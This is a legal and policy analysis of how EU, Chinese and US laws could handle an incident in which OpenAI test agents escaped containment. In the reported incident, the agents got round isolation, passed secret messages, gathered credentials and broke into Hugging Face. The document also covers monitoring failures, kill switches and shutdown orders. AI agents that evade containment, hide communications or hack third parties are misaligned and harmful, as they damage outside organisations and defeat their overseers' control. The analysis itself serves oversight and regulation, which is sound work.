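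Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She had listed the same subjects in August, when the Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, so some of the questions may date from the first round. But in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) dates the questions to October and adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

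On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission had therefore not opened a formal investigation as of 6 December.

Such a case might take years, judging by the Commission's record under the Digital Services Act. The Act's main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X that December and imposed its first fine on the company two years later.

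### What formal proceedings would change

The Commission can demand documents, test a model or request its withdrawal without first opening formal proceedings, which are a step towards a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, this follows from Article 5 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission's rules of procedure, which took effect on 10 August.

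The same article contains the legally doubtful power to issue interim orders. The Commission can use it only in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. The article lets the Commission issue such an order "before opening proceedings". The drafters probably meant that the Commission need not wait for a formal case, but a company could insist on the literal reading, under which the Commission would lose this option once it opened a formal case, just when it had decided that the matter was serious.

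A provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the unredacted file if they promise not to share it with the provider. The Commission has five years after a breach ends to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. For example, if OpenAI committed a breach that ended in July 2026 and the Commission requested information about it that October, the Commission could impose a fine until October 2031. Further steps could extend that deadline to July 2036.

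The rules also let the Commission reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its binding commitments.

The remedy for containment failures is better isolation of models during tests, which the Commission could request as a mitigation measure under Article 93. But that requires an evaluation first, and none of the reports mentions one. A binding commitment could be quicker. The Commission could make a company's plans binding if the company offered them as commitments during a structured dialogue, and in September it was already discussing planned changes to alignment and control techniques with OpenAI and other developers.

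### Does the Act cover internal tests?

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that some lawyers argue the summer's incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Both sides can cite parts of the Act to support their position.

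| Provision | Content | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development | The companies, but only slightly, since they build models to sell |
| Article 2(8) | Excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions | The companies |
| Article 3(63) | Leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before release out of the definition of a general-purpose model | The companies |
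| Article 52 | Requires notice to the Commission within two weeks once a provider knows that a model will meet the systemic-risk criteria | The Commission |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Requires providers to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development, release or use | The Commission |
| Recital 114 | Calls for measures along the model's entire lifecycle | The Commission |
| Recital 115 | Expects a report if a model's development or use causes a serious incident | The Commission |

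The companies' best argument starts with Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model. Article 55 applies only to such models with systemic risk, so a developer has no duties under it for a prototype that doesn't yet meet the definition, and the recitals can't change this.

The Commission can answer that this reading makes parts of the Act pointless, because Article 55 would have no reason to mention risks from development if the duty began only after development was over. The notification duty can also apply during training, before anyone outside the company uses the model.

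A compromise reading fits the text best. Recital 97 leaves prototypes out of the definition but adds that a provider must comply if it later puts the model on the market. A company that released a model in Europe would then have to show that it had dealt with the risks of developing it, including any escape during a test. If it never released the model, the Act would probably not apply. This reading would protect Europeans less than the Commission's, since a model can attack a hospital's computers whether or not its developer ever releases it.

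The Commission could also argue from the exception for real-world testing, though this argument is weaker. Once an agent reaches the internet and attacks a real company, the test no longer takes place only in a laboratory. But Article 3 defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, meant to gather reliable data, and an accidental escape does not easily fit that definition.

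OpenAI's conduct gives the Commission some support, since the company reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office even though it happened during an internal test. But according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company might also report an incident just to be safe.

### When the model is already on the market

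The research argument is much weaker if Europeans could already use the model that escaped. The exclusions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) apply only before a model reaches the market, so the duties to reduce risks and report incidents would cover the developer's own tests as well as its customers' use.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main pre-training run and count the provider's later changes as part of the same model. A test version of a marketed model would therefore remain covered, even if the company objected that it was a special version, for instance one without the usual refusals. A successor from a new pre-training run would count as a new model and might still be exempt. The guidelines don't bind the courts, however.

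If a test involved both a marketed model and an unreleased one, the Commission could build its case on the marketed one alone. It could also avoid the research question by arguing that the escape revealed weak risk management across the company, which looks like its safest route to a fine. Companies often use the same staff and monitoring tools for released and unreleased models. If monitors missed an agent's attack for days during a test, the Commission could reasonably ask whether they would notice an attack by a public model. It would then have to prove a failure concerning the public model, using the escape as evidence.

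### Earlier conduct, older models and the code of practice

OpenAI has another defence, because the Hugging Face attack happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. EU law generally forbids penalties that did not apply when the conduct took place. The Commission could overcome this defence by showing that the breach continued into August, for example because OpenAI's containment was still inadequate.

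Models marketed before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this extra time probably won't help either company much, because a model from a new pre-training run in 2026 doesn't get it. A company could argue that a later update of an older model keeps the 2027 deadline, and the guidelines' broad view of a model's lifecycle would give that argument some support.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out ways to meet the Act's duties, also affects how the Commission handles these cases. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, as Christoph notes. Signatories can expect more trust from the Commission, while other providers can expect more requests and must explain their compliance in greater detail.

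The code's safety chapter commits signatories to managing systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. It also goes beyond the harms listed in Article 3 by asking signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, normally within five days. OpenAI and Anthropic can still argue that a voluntary code can't extend the Act to research the Act exempts, but it would be awkward for them to claim they hadn't expected the Commission to ask about internal tests.

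### Staff and technical capacity

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web reported in July that the unit due to use the new powers had 36 people. Pour Demain recommended 160 people, four times Virkkunen's figure of 40.

The Office has much stronger powers to inspect a model. Under Article 2 of the procedural rules, the European Commission may demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the provider's employees can use. It may also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't watch the tests. But the Office needs staff who can use this access well. To examine how an agent escaped, it would need specialists in computer security as well as AI, and the provider's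 engineers would know the system much better than any inspector.

The AI Office gets some outside help. The scientific panel had held its first meeting by early August, and the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Office, and Anthropic offered that agency access to its Mythos model. According to the European Commission, the Office has also sought contractors for technical work on AI safety, and one part of the tender covers the evaluation of AI agents.

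When the Commission judges whether outside experts are independent for an evaluation, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it could exclude some of the best candidates, because many people gain experience with frontier models by testing them for the developers.

The Digital Omnibus left Article 93 unchanged but expanded the AI Office's duties. The Office now supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines, in addition to systems that companies build on their own models. Since 2 December it has also had to enforce the new ban on non-consensual sexual content in the products it supervises. The Omnibus also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, or until August 2028 for systems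 built into regulated products. This delay mainly reduces the work of the national authorities that would have enforced most of those rules.

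## OpenAI's July 2026 test escape under each law

In July 2026, some OpenAI models escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No authority publicly ordered OpenAI to stop or change anything. When OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, the European Commission's powers over models were 12 days from taking effect, and sponsors had not yet introduced the Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills. If all these laws had been in force then, some would have let authorities order a shutdown that day, while others would not have let them order anything.

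### What happened

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model called Internal Model 1 carried out most of the attack. It is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing to vetted partners on 26 June, played a smaller part. Agents running on it copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI tested both models with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure their full hacking ability.

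The test system was meant to keep the agents off the open internet and isolated from one another. They got around both restrictions, shared what they learned, and searched other companies' computers for answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Neither company's account includes a figure for the damage.

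OpenAI missed several warnings, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service |
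| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service; agents regain internet access |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects unusual activity and begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Until 20 July, nobody would have known where to send an order. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it, but not whether they ran on a company's hosted model or on one the attacker had downloaded.

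### What an authority could have ordered on 21 July

| Law | Internal Model 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably nothing | Repair, restriction or withdrawal, if it was on the EU market | Days for an urgent restriction; probably weeks for a repair |
| China's rules, if a Chinese company had run the test | Changes demanded at a summons | The same, and perhaps suspension of the public service | At once |
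| SB 1047 | A court injunction, if the test broke the act | The same | Days or weeks |
| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | Nothing | Nothing | No power to order |
| Kill Switch Act | Shutdown or a milder step, if several disputed definitions are met | The same | The same day |
| FRONTIER Act | Suspension or restriction, if Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk | The same | The same day |

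The EU AI Act probably did not cover Internal Model 1, because OpenAI had never put it on the market and the Act exempts much research before release. Whether the Act covered GPT-5.6 Sol depends on who the first partners were. Supplying the model to a business customer in France would probably have put it on the EU market, but supplying it only to American partners for use in the United States would not have.

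If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, the Commission could have requested documents immediately and, in an urgent case, a restriction or withdrawal. A withdrawal would have been hard to justify. OpenAI later found that, in the same kind of test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is the company's own measurement, but it suggests that customers had a much safer version than the one that escaped. A request for better monitoring of tests would have made more sense, but the Commission would probably have had to evaluate the model first.

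OpenAI doesn't offer its models in mainland China, so this comparison uses a hypothetical Chinese company that had the same accident. The Interim Measures on generative AI would not have covered an internal test. But officials could probably have used the Cybersecurity Law to summon the company's head that day and demand changes, because that law covers security incidents on any computer network. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, which would surely count as an incident. The officials wouldn't have needed to decide whether the model was on the market, how much it earned or how dangerous it was. It is less clear whether they could have made the company give up the model.

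### The meaning of a reasonable test in California

SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it exempted "reasonable evaluation". The Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge that OpenAI's test fell outside the exemption.

OpenAI could have argued that a test of hacking ability needs a model with its safeguards lowered, because otherwise the developer would underestimate what a thief or a careless customer could do with it. The state could have accepted this and still objected to how OpenAI ran the test. A team had seen agents reach the internet in late May, and the company resumed testing in July without understanding the extent of the problem. OpenAI used software to monitor models' written reasoning on many training runs, but not on these tests. It later estimated that an improved version of this software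 would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

On these facts, the state would have had a good argument that the evaluation wasn't reasonable. It would also have had to show an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, which is harder to infer from the theft of some datasets. A breach of OpenAI's own safety protocol would have been easier to prove and also enough for an injunction.

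California's enacted law, SB 53, was in force in July, but it gave nobody the power to stop the test and may not have required OpenAI to report what happened. The published accounts mention no deaths or injuries, so the loss of control would not have counted as an incident. Deceiving the developer could have counted, but it is unclear whether the agents' secret messages were deceptive or just forbidden. If they were deceptive and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had until 4 August to report them, counting from its discovery on 20 July.

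A company's own promises could have mattered more. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some development for two weeks, partly because an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework, at which OpenAI had committed to pause development. If that promise was part of the framework OpenAI published under SB 53, the Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to $1 million if OpenAI had broken it. However, Astra took no part in the July attack, and the promise didn't prevent the tests that led to it.

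### Revenue, testing and goals in the Kill Switch bill

The Kill Switch bill would have let the Secretary of Homeland Security act on 21 July, after consulting two other officials. OpenAI could have disputed any order on three grounds.

One is the $500 million revenue test, which uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Internal Model 1 had earned nothing, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned nothing in 2025 because OpenAI hadn't released it yet. If the test applies to each model separately, both would seem to fall outside the bill. Officials could have replied that OpenAI's older models already made it a covered company, and that an incident at a covered company can involve any of its systems that cost more than $100 million of computing to develop. This seems the better reading, but the bill's wording leaves the question open.

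The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The text before the US House of Representatives defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that had reached Hugging Face's servers were no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's test was still running during the attack, so a court could reasonably have decided either way on whether the exclusion applied. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article about the incident, notes that the sponsors cited the attack as an example even though their bill has this exclusion.

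OpenAI's third argument would have been that the models pursued the goal it had given them and only their methods were unintended. Under the bill, loss of control means pursuing a goal that the developer or operator didn't intend, and OpenAI (2026) first described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The Secretary would probably still have won this argument, because OpenAI's August report describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group. The bill's examples of loss of control also include a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission.

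None of the three disputes depends on the amount of damage, because loss of control doesn't require damage. If the Secretary had relied instead on unintended conduct, which requires 10 deaths or $100 million in losses, the published facts would not have been enough.

### Catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER bill

The FRONTIER bill avoids those disputes because section 8 of the text before the US House of Representatives covers a developer's training and internal use of a frontier model, with no revenue test or exception for structured testing. To be covered, Internal Model 1 would have to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is likely given its scale.

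The Secretary of Commerce would have had more trouble showing an imminent catastrophic risk. Nothing in the published accounts suggests harm near the bill's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. But the finding concerns harm that could happen. The agents had gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers, and other companies build products from the models and datasets on its site. If the agents had planted faults in those files, the damage could have spread widely.

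OpenAI would have answered that the agents were trying to get test answers and that it had already begun stopping the tests. An order would therefore have been easier to defend on 12 July, with the attack under way, than on 21 July. The best case for an order on 21 July was to restrict any restart, because OpenAI had already repaired its system once that month and resumed testing, and the agents had escaped again. An order under section 8 can depend on whether specified safeguards are in place, so the Secretary could have made new tests conditional on stronger isolation and constant monitoring.

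A provisional order issued on 21 July could have lasted until 4 September without court review of the evidence. It would normally also have covered models derived from Internal Model 1.

The bill's reporting duty might have helped more than the order. It gives a developer 72 hours to report a loss of control, even a harmless one. If the unauthorised internet access in late May qualified, Commerce could have received a report by early June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. This is uncertain because the bill doesn't define loss of control and the staff who handled the July security incident didn't understand what their colleagues had seen in May.

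### Could an order have stopped the models?

OpenAI could easily have obeyed an order to shut down Internal Model 1. It had begun stopping the tests on its own initiative, and by 28 July it had deactivated and encrypted the model.

In July, the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about eight days before OpenAI detected them, and a faster way to stop them would not have shortened that time. Since August, OpenAI has expected staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. After its September pause, OpenAI reported that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

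The 35-second figure also comes from OpenAI. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed in September. An inspector could check the new system with an unannounced drill.

Stopping a model doesn't remove what it has already set up elsewhere. The agents had used four accounts on other companies' services in the attack, including one to relay traffic and another to store data. Hugging Face itself had to rebuild its compromised machines and replace credentials, which could not have been accomplished through an order to OpenAI.

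### Published weights and dependent customers

If the attacker had used downloaded weights, the developer could have obeyed every order without stopping the attack. It could have removed the weights from its site and asked other sites to do the same, but the attacker's copy would have kept working. Officials would have had to find the attacker or the company renting out the computers. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, so the developer may be unable to stop a future attack of this kind.

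The same property helped the defenders. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. A government order suspending a hosted model could also leave a security team without a model it needs, possibly during an attack. Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

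Hospitals and power companies can prepare in a similar way, but a backup takes time to test, and if an order came without warning, they might lose the model before the replacement worked. An official could reduce this risk by first blocking the dangerous feature or by letting listed customers keep access. The developer of a hosted model can do either on its end. But in June, Anthropic had to cut off all users because it couldn't sort them by nationality, so even a narrow order needs a way to identify the users it covers.

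### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to train on a stored copy of the web, reached the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The pause, which ended on 1 October, shows that a large developer can stop internal work for days, including training runs to which most of the laws could not easily be applied.

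It also shows the limits of leaving the decision to the company. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the wider halt came hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September, five days after the escape. An official who learned of the escape on the first day could have ordered a wider halt immediately. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it judged that for itself. Under the FRONTIER bill, an order to halt would have stated the criteria for lifting it.

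An official would have needed to check OpenAI's assurances independently. The company admitted that in its safety case, the written argument that its training was safe enough, it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

Both House bills would allow the Secretary to act but not require it, so even a well-designed power would depend on the Secretary's willingness to use it. According to Condon, when OpenAI paused in September, President Trump told reporters that the United States wasn't going to be "putting on brakes".

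### The price of ten days' defiance

If a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue ignored an order for ten days, it would take in about $1.37 billion in that time. The table shows what it might pay, counting each day as one violation. Under two bills in the table, the violation would instead be offering a model that the company wasn't allowed to deploy.

| Law or bill | Calculation | Possible penalty |
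|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | 10 × $20 million | Up to $200 million |
| FRONTIER Act | 10 × $10 million | Up to $100 million; prison for wilful violations |
| S.5616, the Senate's 2024 review-office bill | 10 × $1 million | Up to $10 million; prison for knowing deployment |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 10 × at least $1 million | At least $10 million, with no stated maximum |
| SB 1047 | Contempt of court | Set by the judge |
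| EU AI Act | 3% of $50 billion | Up to $1.5 billion |

California's SB 53 has no line in the table because it provides no order that a company could defy.

The European fine is the only fixed amount that exceeds ten days' revenue. The company would have to remain in violation for 75 days under the Kill Switch bill, or 150 days under the FRONTIER bill, before the maximum penalty reached $1.5 billion. But the Commission's fine doesn't grow each day, and the Commission would impose it only after hearing the company. The American penalties start to build up at once, although the government must prove the violation before it can collect them.

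A company would also compare the fine with the sales it would lose by obeying. A European withdrawal would cost it only European sales. If those made up a quarter of its revenue, a $1.5 billion fine would equal about 44 days of European sales. An American shutdown order could cost it much more.

A company that obeyed an order to stop running an internal model like Internal Model 1 would lose research time rather than sales. That time could be worth more to it than $20 million a day if the model was helping to build the next one. Defiance would also be harder to detect than with a public service, because customers notice whether a public service is still running. The government would need inspectors with access to the company's computers to find out whether an internal model was still running.
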